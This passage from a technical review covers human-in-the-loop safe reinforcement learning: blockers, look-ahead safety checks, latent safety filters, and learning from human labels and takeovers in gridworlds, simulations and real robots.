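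The number of catastrophes also depends on how often the agent attempts dangerous actions. The model-free blocker missed 4% of dangers in its test. At that rate, the 157 catastrophes would require about 3,900 attempts, or three per episode. This is possible because a blocked agent survives and can try again, whereas an unprotected agent enters the water at most once per episode. Even a blocker with high recall may therefore do little to reduce the total if the agent keeps trying.

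### Which part of the method helped

At least three things could explain the hybrid agent's lower totals. Its blocker may have had better training data. Its policy started from successful examples, so it may have needed less trial and error. It may also have taken fewer risky steps, because a planner that heads for the goal spends less time near the water than an agent that wanders, and finishes each episode in fewer steps.

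Without a blocker, the hybrid agent still had 70% fewer catastrophes in the 4×4 grid and 47% fewer in Island Navigation, which rules out the first explanation. This is good evidence that the model-based start reduces danger by itself, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from the better starting policy and how much from taking fewer risky steps. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed to count catastrophes per step and for each phase of training, or to give the policy-gradient agent the same successful examples without the planning phase.

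The comparison with blockers, 7 against 54 and 22 against 157, mixes all three. If the blocker had been equally effective for both agents on the island, it would have cut the hybrid agent's catastrophes by 16%, from 100 to about 84, but the hybrid agent had only 22. Its blocker may have had better training data, or the agent may have rarely gone where its blocker was unreliable. Swapping the two blockers between the agents would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Prakash and colleagues did not report such a test.

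It is also doubtful that the better data came from using the learned model. If the human watched the first 25 episodes of the run, as the procedure states, the agent was still moving at random and the planner had not yet chosen any actions. At the same rate of 40 steps per episode, even 2,000 labelled steps would fit within the 50 random episodes. Prakash and colleagues suggest that their blocker was trained on a better spread of situations because the model-free agent explored less randomly. If that is right, a model-free agent could get the same benefit by moving at random while the human watches. Elsewhere, though, they describe the data as coming from a model-based policy, which would mean that the planner helped produce it.

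An agent that moves at random, like the beginner in Pong, makes many dangerous attempts per hour of human oversight. Moving at random is also the most dangerous way to behave once the human has left. In episodes 26 to 50, the agent was still moving at random, and only a new blocker protected it.

### Reusing the model and the blocker

Prakash and colleagues suggest that their method could save more human time on later tasks. For example, suppose a robot has learned to move around a room without knocking anything over. For a new task in the same room, an engineer would write a new reward function for the planner and keep both the dynamics model and the blocker. They left testing this for future work, so the evidence has to come from other experiments.

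There is fairly good evidence that a learned dynamics model can be reused for new tasks. Nagabandi and colleagues trained one model per simulated robot on random movements, then had the robot follow different paths, including curves and U-turns, by changing only the hand-written reward function. The 2019 network predicts the reward as well as the next state, and its reward predictions would be wrong for a new task.

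The case for reusing a blocker on a new task is weaker. The Pong blocker of Saunders and colleagues worked with several other agents, but they all played Pong. A new task can take the robot to places where the human never watched it. It can also change which actions are dangerous. For example, a blocker trained while a robot vacuums might learn to stop it from touching wine glasses, and would then stop it from washing them when its task is to do the dishes.

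Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, tested a related idea in simulation. They let an agent practise where failures did no harm and trained a "safety critic" to estimate the risk of a later failure:

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + \big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big].$$

Here $I(s)$ is 1 if the agent has already failed and 0 otherwise, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. On the new task, the agent could take only actions whose estimated risk was below a set limit, or the least risky one if none qualified. A four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second then learned to walk at 0.4. It fell in about 5% of cases, while an agent without the critic fell about three times as often. In a task of turning a cube in a robot hand, the critic reduced drops, but the agent without it did the task better.

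Knowledge about danger can carry over to a similar task, though in these experiments it reduced failures but did not eliminate them. Srinivasan and colleagues also proved that the agent's risk stays below the limit, assuming that the critic is accurate, a safe action always exists, and the practice data covers the new task's states and actions. The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy when the robot has to go somewhere new.

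One could easily test the 2019 proposal directly by moving the goal to the other side of the island, keeping the old blocker, and counting how often the robot enters the water. Success would not be very informative, because the blocker's training data may already cover the whole island.

### The limits of a very small world

The 4×4 grid has 16 positions and four actions, so there are only 64 possible decisions. With 1,000 labelled steps, the human judges each one about 16 times on average. A table of the human's answers could replace the neural network. Island Navigation has at most 100 cells and 400 decisions, although the blocker has to recognise them from pictures. A blocker hardly needs to generalise in environments this small, but it would have to in a real building or on a road.

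The best agent still had 22 catastrophes on the island, about one in every 55 episodes. Prakash and colleagues used an imperfect blocker to make differences between the agents easier to see. Their blocker with 2,000 labels made no mistakes in its test and would probably have done better. But they did not report a run with it, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent can learn without a catastrophe.

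The experiments did not measure how many hours the human spent. In the comparison of catastrophes, the blockers had the same 1,000 steps of labelling, so the hybrid agent was safer but took as much human effort to supervise. The claim that it saves time is based on the blocker scores. People needed 0.8 seconds per observation in Pong, and at that rate cutting 2,000 labels to 1,000 would save about 13 minutes. It is unknown whether the number of labels would still be halved in a task that takes months to supervise.

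The study is now mainly of historical interest because later work moved to continuous control and then to real robots. In 2021, Xu and colleagues had a human watch the agent for about three hours in the puck world and five hours with a simulated four-legged robot. At their pace of 0.1 seconds per label, three hours is about 108,000 labels, a hundred times as many as in the gridworlds. To get enough dangerous examples, they hid the collision penalty from the agent and sometimes started it close to an obstacle, neither of which requires a learned model. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), Yin, Zhang and colleagues trained a real robot hand with a world model that also predicts when the operator will take over.

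In both gridworlds, the agent moves one cell at a time and can always stop at the water's edge, so every catastrophe is local. The 2019 blocker evaluates only the current state and the proposed action. This is enough in the gridworlds, but not for a puck that has to start braking many steps before the forbidden zone.

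## Checking predicted futures before each action

In 2021, Xu and colleagues developed a method called MBHI that also works against non-local catastrophes. Before every action, MBHI simulates the next few steps in a learned model and blocks the action if the simulation reaches a catastrophe. In simulated tasks, it had fewer catastrophes than the methods Xu's team compared it with. Later researchers built similar checks for real robots. These prevented most accidents in familiar conditions, but some largely failed when objects moved in ways the training data had not covered.

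### From a proposed action to a decision

MBHI uses two ensembles of networks, one of blockers and one of dynamics models. The blockers are classifiers that learn from the human's decisions. They classify a state as catastrophic or not without considering a proposed action, whereas the blockers in the gridworlds took both the state and the action as input. Using several networks of each kind makes one network's mistake less likely to decide the outcome.

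At each step, the check works as follows:

1. The agent's current policy proposes an action.
2. The dynamics models predict the state that would follow. The policy then picks an action for that imagined state, the models predict the next one, and so on for $H$ steps, where $H$ is the look-ahead length.
3. The blockers estimate how likely each imagined state is to be a catastrophe.
4. MBHI compares the highest of these estimates with a threshold.
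5. If the estimate is below the threshold, the agent executes the action. Otherwise, MBHI blocks it, and model predictive control (MPC) chooses a replacement.

Let $\hat{s}_{t+k}$ be the state imagined $k$ steps ahead, and let $B(\hat{s})$ be the blockers' combined estimate for a state. The catastrophe probability of the proposed action is then

$$P_{\text{cat}}(s_t,a_t) = \max_{1 \le k \le H} B(\hat{s}_{t+k}).$$

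The maximum makes sense because one collision is enough to ruin a trajectory. Suppose the estimates for five imagined states are 0.01, 0.02, 0.10, 0.98 and 0.40. The maximum of 0.98 reflects the likely collision in the fourth state, which the average of only 0.30 would hide.

The replacement action also has to vary more than in Pong, where "up" always moved the paddle away from danger. The right way to save a puck depends on its speed, its direction and the position of the zone. The MPC planner uses the learned model to search for actions that keep the predicted danger low. The reward that Xu and colleagues print for this planner *adds* the catastrophe probability, which would draw the agent towards danger, so the plus sign is probably a misprint for a minus sign.

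MBHI also gives the agent a bonus for exploring, which helps it collect varied data for its models. An ordinary exploration bonus is risky here. The agent has rarely visited the states near a catastrophe, so they would earn some of the largest bonuses. MBHI therefore masks the bonus wherever it predicts danger. In simplified form, the agent learns from the reward

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\, m(s,a)\, u(s,a),$$

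where $u$ measures how unfamiliar the situation is, $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus, and the mask $m$ is 0 if the catastrophe probability exceeds the threshold and 1 otherwise. A common choice for $u$ is ensemble disagreement, the spread between the predictions of several networks. The mask only helps with dangers that the blockers recognise. An unfamiliar danger that they miss still earns the agent a bonus, and probably a large one.

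### How far ahead the puck has to look

The two versions of the puck world show why the look-ahead length matters. In PuckWorld-L, the slow-braking version, a puck braking fully from its top speed of 0.025 needs 13 steps to stop. It covers 0.023 in the first step, 0.021 in the second, and so on, for a total of 0.144.

A look-ahead of fewer than 13 steps is often enough. If the policy doesn't brake, the puck in the prediction keeps moving at top speed and reaches the zone much sooner than a braking puck would. A look-ahead of $H$ steps reveals the collision once the zone is within $0.025H$. The puck moves 0.025 between checks, so it is between $0.025(H-1)$ and $0.025H$ from the zone when MBHI first blocks it.

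| Look-ahead length | Distance left at the first block | What happens if the puck then brakes fully |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.025 | It enters the zone |
| 6 | 0.125 to 0.150 | It stops in time only if more than 0.144 is left |
| 7 | 0.150 to 0.175 | It stops in time |
| 10 | 0.225 to 0.250 | It stops with at least 0.08 to spare |

These figures assume perfect models, perfect blockers and a puck heading straight for a zone too wide to steer around. Under those assumptions, seven steps are enough to save a puck whose policy would keep it moving at full speed.

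A policy that brakes slightly too late is harder to detect. Suppose the puck is 0.167 from the zone at top speed, and its policy will coast for one more step and then brake fully. In ten imagined steps, the puck travels 0.160 and stays outside the zone, so the action passes the check. But after coasting, the real puck has 0.142 left and needs 0.144 to stop. A look-ahead of 12 steps would have shown the collision while the puck could still stop in time. The look-ahead the agent needs therefore depends on its policy as well as its brakes, and the policy changes throughout training.

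Xu and colleagues tried different look-ahead lengths and used ten steps in PuckWorld-L and one in PuckWorld-H. One step is enough in PuckWorld-H because the puck can stop in a single step.

### An easier job for the human, with one exception

With MBHI, the human only has to say whether a state is bad. They no longer have to judge how quickly the puck can stop, because the dynamics model predicts which actions lead to bad states. If the puck's brakes changed, the engineers would have to retrain the dynamics model, but the human's labels would still be useful because the forbidden zone would be the same.

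This makes labelling easier, but it does not make the labelling period safe. If a real machine is running while the person labels its states, somebody still has to stop it before an accident. Otherwise, the examples of bad states have to come from a simulator, from recordings of past accidents, or from accidents that the engineers can tolerate.

Xu and colleagues also needed about three hours of human time for Reacher, a simulated arm that moves its tip to a target. The puck world took three hours, and Ant, the four-legged robot, took five. These times are close to the 4.4 hours for Pong, although MBHI also had to deal with non-local catastrophes. The tasks differ too much for the comparison to show how many hours the learned model saved.

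As in Space Invaders, choosing where some episodes started reduced these hours. Starting close to an obstacle is easy and safe in a simulator, but a real car would have to be placed in front of a wall repeatedly, with the person relied on to stop it. Many real machines also cannot start from an arbitrary position and speed.

### Results, and the settings behind them

Xu and colleagues tested MBHI on five simulated tasks, including both puck worlds, Reacher and Ant, using five random seeds. MBHI learned from less experience than the baselines and had fewer catastrophes. The researchers show the catastrophe counts only in graphs, so the exact size of the difference is unclear.

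Five runs are also too few to establish that catastrophes are rare. If a method had no catastrophes in five runs, the true rate could still be as high as 45% of runs (at 95% confidence). The experiments are reasonable evidence that looking ahead helps, but they provide little evidence about whether a person could safely stop supervising.

The results also depend on settings that the researchers chose for each task, including the threshold, which was 0.96 or 0.99. Neural classifiers often give scores close to 0 or 1 that do not match real probabilities, so the threshold's exact value matters less than which states fall on each side of it. An action with a score of 0.95 would pass at either threshold, but its real chance of catastrophe may not be 95%. In the example above, where the highest estimate is 0.98, a threshold of 0.96 would stop the agent and a threshold of 0.99 would let it continue.

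A high threshold may also compensate for taking the maximum. Suppose the blockers wrongly flag 1% of safe states and these mistakes are independent. A one-step check then stops 1% of safe actions, but a ten-step check stops nearly 10%, because one false alarm is enough to stop an action. The increase would be smaller in practice, since neighbouring states resemble each other and mistakes tend to cluster. Model errors can also accumulate along a longer imagined trajectory, as *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out.

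An engineer can use a puck's speed and brakes to calculate how many steps ahead to predict, but the right number is much less obvious for a robot that must avoid spilling a drink.

### Finding the states from which failure is certain

With a look-ahead of ten steps, MBHI may stop a puck that is 0.25 from the zone, although the puck could safely continue at top speed for another four steps. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) estimated whether the robot could still avoid failure if it did its best from then on. This approach does not require choosing a look-ahead length, and it does not judge an action by what the current policy would do next.

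They call their method Latent Safety Filters. A world model first compresses camera images into a *latent state* $z$, a list of numbers that summarises the scene. People label the images in which a failure is already visible, and a classifier $\ell(z)$ learns to give those states a negative score and safe states a positive one. The software then looks for a function $V$ that satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a} V(z')\Big\},$$

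where $z'$ is the latent state that the model predicts after action $a$. $V(z)$ is negative if a failure has already happened, or if even the best action leads to a state with a negative value. The label for a visible failure thus spreads backwards to every state from which the failure is unavoidable. For a puck at top speed, 0.10 from the zone, $\ell$ is still positive, but $V$ is negative because the puck can no longer stop.

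$V$ cannot be computed exactly for states with hundreds of dimensions, so the researchers approximated it by reinforcement learning inside the world model. This also produced a fallback policy, which takes over when the proposed action would lead to a state whose value is too low. In one simulated task, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The labels covered only the end of the accident, and the classifier recognised the failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen. Because $V$ was learned in the world model, it already indicated at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, that failure was unavoidable.

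In the main hardware test, a robot arm picked up an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recorded attempts, 1,000 of them random movements, and the researchers labelled the visible spills by hand. They tested the filter on a policy they had deliberately trained to grasp the bag at the wrong end. This policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle. A well-trained policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not seem to hinder it.

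The sample is small, but the result is more convincing than a simulation because nobody had to write down the physics of a soft bag full of sweets. However, Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict, so the training data has to include some unsafe behaviour. In 150 of the recorded attempts, a person had the robot spill the sweets on purpose. Deliberate failures are acceptable when the robot is spilling Skittles, but not when they would injure someone.

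The filter still worked with Skittles bags in other colours and with a new tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer, so a test that varied only the colours would have overstated how well it generalises. With one of these bags, the filter started to intervene before the spill but could not stop it. The researchers suspect that the image encoder recognised the similar bags but that the dynamics model could not predict how the stiffer material would move.

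### How much the predicted future adds

A classifier that uses only the current situation and the planned action might prevent many accidents by itself. Measuring what prediction adds therefore requires comparing the same check with and without the predicted future. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with a system that closely resembles MBHI.

Their robot plans a short sequence of 16 commands at a time. Its world model generates images of the likely outcome, and a small network scores the risk of each command and of the sequence as a whole. If the highest score reaches a threshold, the robot retreats a little and plans again. These are the results from 400 paired trials in simulation:

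| What checked the actions | Trials with a hazard |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.0% |
| The risk network, without imagined images | 16.8% |
| The risk network, with imagined images | 10.8% |

A classifier that did not use predicted images achieved 10.2 percentage points of the 16.2-point reduction, and adding the images contributed the other six. The images improved detection most for slips and dropped objects, and less for collisions, which often follow directly from the position the robot is told to move to. This fits the puck example, since prediction is most useful when the danger is not yet apparent in the action.

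The results on a real robot arm were similar. In 60 staged hazard runs, the system reduced the number of hazards from 43 to 13 without the imagined images and to 6 with them. It raised three false alarms in 60 runs without obstacles. On four simulated tasks that the risk network had not trained on, hazards fell from 29.8% to 17.3% of trials. This was a 42% reduction, compared with 60% on the tasks it had trained on.

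In a smaller simulated test, Shan and colleagues replaced the risk network with a perfect detector, which rejected exactly the hazardous sequences, but between 2.5% and 3.8% of trials still had a hazard. The retreat or the robot's next plan may have caused some of these. When a bad action is blocked, the robot also needs a safe alternative, which is why MBHI uses MPC.

Software produced most of this system's roughly 25,000 labelled examples by altering successful demonstrations in simulation, running the altered versions and recording collisions and falls. People checked 258 examples for the real-robot safety test. Automatic labelling saves a great deal of human time, but it requires a simulator and hazards that engineers can define in advance. The method of Xu and colleagues can also learn from a person who recognises a bad state but cannot define it.

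A modest amount of human labelling can be enough when the monitor has to predict only one kind of failure. In *ContactGuard*, Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi (2026) trained a world model on unlabelled recordings, then used about 250 labelled attempts per task to predict whether a robot's grasp would fail. They monitored 50 live attempts at each of four tasks. With a cup, the monitor caught 88% of failures and aborted 8% of good grasps. With a box, it caught every failure but aborted a quarter of good grasps. The monitor doesn't need a planner to find an escape, as it would with a puck at full speed, because stopping just before the gripper closes usually does no harm.

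### When the model is confidently wrong

All these checks can fail if the imagined future is too optimistic. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car had never driven into one of two forbidden areas during training. When the world model imagined the car entering that area, the car vanished from it and reappeared somewhere safe. A danger classifier would have labelled these imagined images safe.

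The researchers responded by treating high ensemble disagreement as a type of failure, so that the filter also steers the robot away from situations where its model's predictions are unreliable. This works only if the networks disagree when they are wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) put a simulated car on a slippery patch that made it move 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement stayed low until the car crashed, because the networks had all learned from data without a slippery patch and made the same wrong prediction. MBHI also uses several dynamics models, which offer no protection against an error they all share.

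Cao and Bansal also tested several filters in 480 runs with a real robot arm that was supposed to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. In familiar conditions, every filter prevented many failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the original Latent Safety Filter prevented few failures, while the version with ensemble disagreement still did well. When camera images were delayed, the best existing filter prevented only half as many failures as Cao and Bansal's own method. They were testing rivals to that method, but the weakness they found agrees with the M&M's result from the Latent Safety Filter's inventors.

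One method compares each prediction with what the cameras show one step later. If the errors grow, it considers a wider range of possible states and chooses its action as if the most dangerous one were real. This catches errors that an ensemble misses, but only after the prediction has gone wrong. For example, a car has to reach a slippery patch before the error appears, which may be too late if it needs a long distance to brake.

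### Why caution also stops safe actions

A stricter filter can prevent a lot of useful work while avoiding few extra accidents. In the task with the three blocks, Nakamura and colleagues also tried a version of the safety critic from *Learning to be Safe*. When they lowered its risk limit from 0.1 to 0.05, the share of runs in which a block fell dropped only from 28% to 22%, while the share in which no block fell but the robot failed to finish rose from 4% to 70%. With their own filter, a block fell in 20% of runs and no runs were left unfinished. Ensemble disagreement can cause the same problem. In a simulated task with a robot arm and a vase, Cao and Bansal found that it exceeded its limit so often that the robot stalled.

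Some of this over-caution comes from information missing from the filter's input. A filter that receives the puck's position but not its speed can't distinguish fast pucks from slow ones, so to stop every fast puck near the zone it must stop the slow ones too, no matter how many labels it has learned from.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how many safe cases a filter must refuse in order to block every recorded danger. The paper divides recorded cases into groups with similar latent states and actions. The *overlap* is the share of safe cases that fall into a group with at least one dangerous case. A filter that makes one decision per group and lets no recorded danger through must refuse at least this share of the safe cases. For example, if 19 of 100 safe cases share a group with a dangerous case, the filter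 must refuse at least those 19. A classifier that can distinguish between cases within a group may do better, unless the latent state has lost all the information needed to tell safe cases from dangerous ones.

World models are prone to this problem because they learn to predict what happens next, and a small obstacle may have little effect on that prediction. Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of using safety labels in a simulated navigation task: training a classifier on the finished world model, including the labels in the world model's training, and training a separate image encoder on the labels alone. When all three filters were calibrated to the same limit on missed dangers, the filter with the separate encoder rejected the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals.

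## Learning more from each human judgement

Most of the checks described so far depend on people to label bad states. One way to learn more from each judgement is to collect it inside the learned model, where a crash does no harm. In a simulated driving task, this cut the human's work to about 71 minutes, not counting the recordings used to train the model. Another way is to train software on each human takeover of a real robot so that it can predict the next one. This has sharply reduced the time people spend steering robots, although someone still has to watch them.

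### Asking about imagined behaviour

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed ReQueST, a method in which a person judges behaviour that has never taken place. ReQueST first trains a world model on recordings of the environment, then searches the model for action sequences that would be useful to ask about. The person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. ReQueST trains a reward network on these labels, and model predictive control (MPC) uses the network to control the agent.

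The search looks for sequences with very high or very low predicted reward, sequences on which several reward networks disagree, and sequences unlike those the person has already judged. High-reward sequences show where the reward network is too optimistic before the agent can exploit the mistake. Low-reward sequences supply the examples of danger that a careful agent rarely produces, so they could lower $\rho$, the number of observations a person gets through per example. An unrestricted search would produce scenes that make no sense to a person, so ReQueST chooses the sequence $\tau$ that maximises

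$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $J$ measures how useful the question would be, $p$ is the probability of the sequence under the world model, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

In a two-dimensional navigation task, the reward network recognised every unsafe state and the agent never entered one. Agents built with the comparison methods failed in 75% of attempts. However, a program answered the questions in place of a person, and the world model learned from random exploration, which could be unsafe.

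In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) used real people both to explore and to judge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional arena while trying not to fall off its edge. Judging clips generated by a learned model took only 10 more hours. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve with the mouse to show how good each moment was. The resulting agent collected two of three apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than a model-free agent. Most of the remaining unsafe events were the contractors' own falls during exploration.

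The model-free agent lost one point for each fall. When Rahtz and colleagues raised the penalty to five or ten points, the agent failed to learn the task.

About 94% of the human time was spent making the recordings, so asking better questions could have saved little of it. ReQueST makes the most sense when suitable recordings already exist.

### DROPJ: a few minutes of driving in the model

ReQueST is also slow because the computer searches for each new question while the person waits. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues let a person create the examples instead. They tested their method, DROPJ, in a top-down racing game where driving on grass or the kerb counts as unsafe. The game stands in for the real world, and the world model is a learned copy of the game.

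1. A world model learns from 600 recorded drives of 1,000 steps each. The researchers drove carefully most of the time and made some deliberate mistakes.
2. A user drives inside the world model with the arrow keys. Ten drives of about 30 seconds are enough, and the user leaves the road on purpose in some of them.
3. The software cuts these drives into clips of 20 steps and shows them in pairs. The user states whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which is better. A reward network learns from 500 answers.
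4. An MPC planner drives the car in the original game, using the world model and the reward network.

Kazantzidis and colleagues also ran ReQueST with a real user. These are the human minutes that each method needed to produce its best agent:

| Activity | ReQueST | DROPJ |
|---|---|---|
| Driving in the world model | 0 | 5 |
| Answering questions | 102 | 66 |
| Waiting for the computer to make questions | 242 | 0 |
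| Total | 344 | 71 |

Neither total includes the time spent on the recordings. If each recorded drive also took 30 seconds, all 600 took about five hours. Fewer might have been enough, since the car still drove reasonably well with a world model trained on only 25 recordings, though it could barely drive with one trained on ten.

### Why the safety reasons help

The reward network adds up its predicted rewards over each clip. If the totals for two clips are $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted probability that the user prefers the first is

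$$p = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

Training adjusts the rewards to bring $p$ close to a target $\mu$, which depends on the user's answers:

| First clip | Second clip | User's preference | Target $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Not asked | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | First | 0.75 |
| Safe | Safe | Neither | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Not asked | 0.5 |

The targets are 0 and 0.25 when the second clip is better. The totals meet a target of 0.75 when they differ by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. No finite difference gives a probability of exactly 1, so training keeps pushing the totals of the safe and unsafe clips apart. Staying on the road then carries more weight in the planner's choices than driving a little faster.

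Kazantzidis and colleagues state this as a theorem about prioritising safety. They prove that safety answers influence the reward network more during training, but the proof does not bound how often the car leaves the road.

In ten test drives, DROPJ spent less time on the grass than two versions that used only preferences, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004 and 0.02). Preferences alone had no clear safety advantage over labelling single steps as good, unsafe or neutral. DROPJ's car slowed down for bends and covered less ground than the better of the two preference-only versions. During training, a model-free agent that learned in the game itself spent about 50,000 steps on the grass.

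A second person repeated the 66 minutes of questions, and the resulting car stayed off the grass in all its test drives. Among the questions with an unsafe clip that both people answered, they disagreed on only 2%. This is encouraging, but we can learn little from two careful users about how a tired or inexperienced one would do. When the researchers deliberately corrupted answers to questions with an unsafe clip, DROPJ tolerated error rates up to about 10% but failed above 15%.

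The method also needed much more work from the user in a harder version of the game with potholes and other cars. The user drove 60 times in the world model and answered 1,500 questions at about nine seconds each, which took more than four hours in total. Mistakes in the imagined images also forced the user to skip more questions. The car still hit things, and giving one hazard more weight usually made it hit others more often. In a version with potholes but no other cars, for example, it swerved onto the grass to avoid the potholes.

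### Where the recordings of danger come from

DROPJ's agent caused no unsafe steps in training because it acted only inside the world model, but that model had learned from drives in which people left the road on purpose. For real machines, Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest using records of past failures or staging harmless ones, such as a vehicle rolling gently into foam or a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain.

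Some tasks may not need any recorded accidents. Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording in which a contractor entered an unsafe state, then retrained the world model and collected new judgements. The agent was about as safe as before. A likely reason is that the contractors had instructions to give low scores for being *near* the edge, which also happens in safe recordings, so the agent could learn to keep its distance without seeing a fall.

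This is unlikely to work when a safe and a dangerous action look the same until the last moment. *WALL-SS* (2026) gives the example of a robot gripper. If nearly every recorded grasp succeeds, the world model may learn that closing the gripper always attaches the object. A person judging its predictions would then see successful lifts where the real robot would drop the object, and more careful labelling would not correct this.

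*WALL-SS* keeps failed attempts. In one procedure, the operator lets the error happen, moves the robot back to roughly where it was, and then performs the action correctly. The world model gets a failure and a success from nearly the same starting point. This is a good way to learn about a missed grasp, but it cannot be used for an accident that breaks the robot.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tries to train a world model without recorded failures. It alters the actions from successful recordings and rewards the model for predictions that match the altered movement and look physically plausible. Plausibility is a weak test for safety, though, because a stiff bag and a soft one could both plausibly spill when a robot lifts them, and the filter has to predict which one will.

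### Correcting a robot inside the model

A person can also show the robot what to do in the imagined world. *Hi-WM* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran a robot's policy inside a world model until it was about to fail. An operator then took over within the model and supplied a short correction, which became training data for the policy.

The software saves intermediate states, so the operator can return to the same near-failure in the model and correct it in several ways. As *Rollback* (2026) points out, a physical environment generally cannot return to exactly the same state. A mistake on a real robot therefore usually gives the operator only one chance to correct it.

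On three real manipulation tasks, these corrections raised the success rate by an average of 37.9 percentage points. The success rate was also 19 points higher than with training in the world model without human corrections. Success in the model correlated strongly with success on the real robot (0.953). A correlation this high means that the model ranks policies well, but it could still make every policy look safer than it is. The results also measure completed tasks rather than accidents.

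### Predicting when the operator will take over

Recorded data may be too poor for a world model to predict how fingers slip on an object. Yin and colleagues therefore kept the human's corrections on the real robot. Their method, WHIRL, trains a 16-joint robot hand mounted on an arm. The operator takes over by pressing a foot pedal, then controls the arm with a 3D mouse and the fingers with a glove. The software records the pedal's position at every step, so each step is labelled with whether the operator was in control, without extra work.

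A policy learned from 15 to 30 demonstrations provides the basic movements, and reinforcement learning adds small corrections to them. WHIRL's world model has four outputs, or prediction heads, each of which looks one step ahead:

- the next state, from an ensemble of five networks;
- the reward;
- whether the attempt will end, for example because the hand drops the object;
- whether the human will be in control.

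WHIRL has two further networks: an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates their long-term return. As well as following the critic, the actor tries to increase

$$J = \hat r - \hat d - 0.4\,\hat p - u,$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $\hat d$ the probability that the attempt ends, $\hat p$ the probability of a takeover, and $u$ the ensemble disagreement. The takeover term warns the actor earlier than $\hat d$ does, because operators usually step in before the object falls. The one-step prediction thus borrows some of the operator's own foresight. With a puck that brakes slowly, this would help only if the operator took over while there was still room to stop.

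### Why the takeover prediction stays out of the reward

Yin and colleagues decided against the simpler method of subtracting the takeover probability from the reward, because a takeover is not always a sign of danger. It also depends on how cautious and attentive the operator is.

A mistaken penalty in the reward spreads, because the critic passes it back to every state that leads to the penalized one. With WHIRL's discount factor of 0.97, a state 20 steps earlier would still carry about 54% of the penalty. If one nervous operator always took over near the drawer handle, the robot might learn to avoid the whole approach to the handle. Yin and colleagues put the prediction only in the actor's objective, which keeps the operator's habits out of the critic. They can also switch the effect off by setting one number to zero. The actor can still become too cautious where takeovers are likely.

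Another successful method, from Peng, Liu and Zhou's *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025), does the opposite. It gives a value of +1 to the human's actions and −1 to the actions the human interrupted, and deliberately lets these values spread to other states. Their robots learned without a world model from about seven minutes of human supervision. In a corridor, the trained robot stopped in all 20 tests where a person suddenly appeared in front of it, and got past moving people in 18 of 20.

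The two results are compatible because Peng and colleagues used no task reward. Their robot learned only from the human's behaviour, so there was no other value estimate to distort. Their experiment also shows that short, simple tasks may not need a learned model.

### Results on five tasks

Yin and colleagues compared WHIRL with a version that learned from takeovers without a world model. They tested the finished policies with no human help except an emergency stop.

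| Task | Demonstrations only | Takeovers, no world model | WHIRL | p-value for the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 20/30 | 25/30 | 30/30 | 0.026 |
| Pick up a LEGO piece | 19/30 | 23/30 | 29/30 | 0.026 |
| Pick up and place an object | 13/30 | 18/30 | 27/30 | 0.008 |
| Pull open a drawer | 11/20 | 15/20 | 19/20 | 0.091 |
| Open a drawer, put an object in, close it | 7/20 | 12/20 | 17/20 | 0.078 |

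WHIRL did better on every task, although only the result for placing an object would remain statistically significant after the usual correction for five comparisons. More seriously, each figure comes from a single training run with one operator, so more test trials would measure that policy more precisely but would not show whether a second run would turn out as well. The success rate is also a rough measure of safety, because it counts running out of time and dropping the object as equal failures.

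To check where the gain came from, the researchers set the weight of the takeover prediction to zero on the LEGO and drawer tasks. The robot then needed human help for longer than with full WHIRL, but for less time than without a world model. This suggests that the takeover prediction and the rest of the model both reduced the human time needed.

The largest reduction in human control was on the drawer task. Over the last five training attempts, the operator controlled 1.8% of steps with WHIRL, 84% less than the 11.3% without the world model. If each attempt lasted the full 22.5 seconds, the operator steered for about 2 seconds in total instead of 13, but had to watch for all 112 seconds either way. The measure doesn't count this watching time.

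The operator followed a fixed rule of taking over only if the robot was about to leave its workspace, had dropped the object or had lost its grip. This makes the comparison fairer, though the operator knew which method was running. However, the model learned one person's application of one rule, and Yin and colleagues warn that a more or less cautious operator might require recalibration.

### Letting software decide when to intervene

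Once software can predict trouble, it can also do some of the correcting. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, built a system that steps in when a robot stops making progress. It estimates progress $V_t$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and scores the last eight steps by

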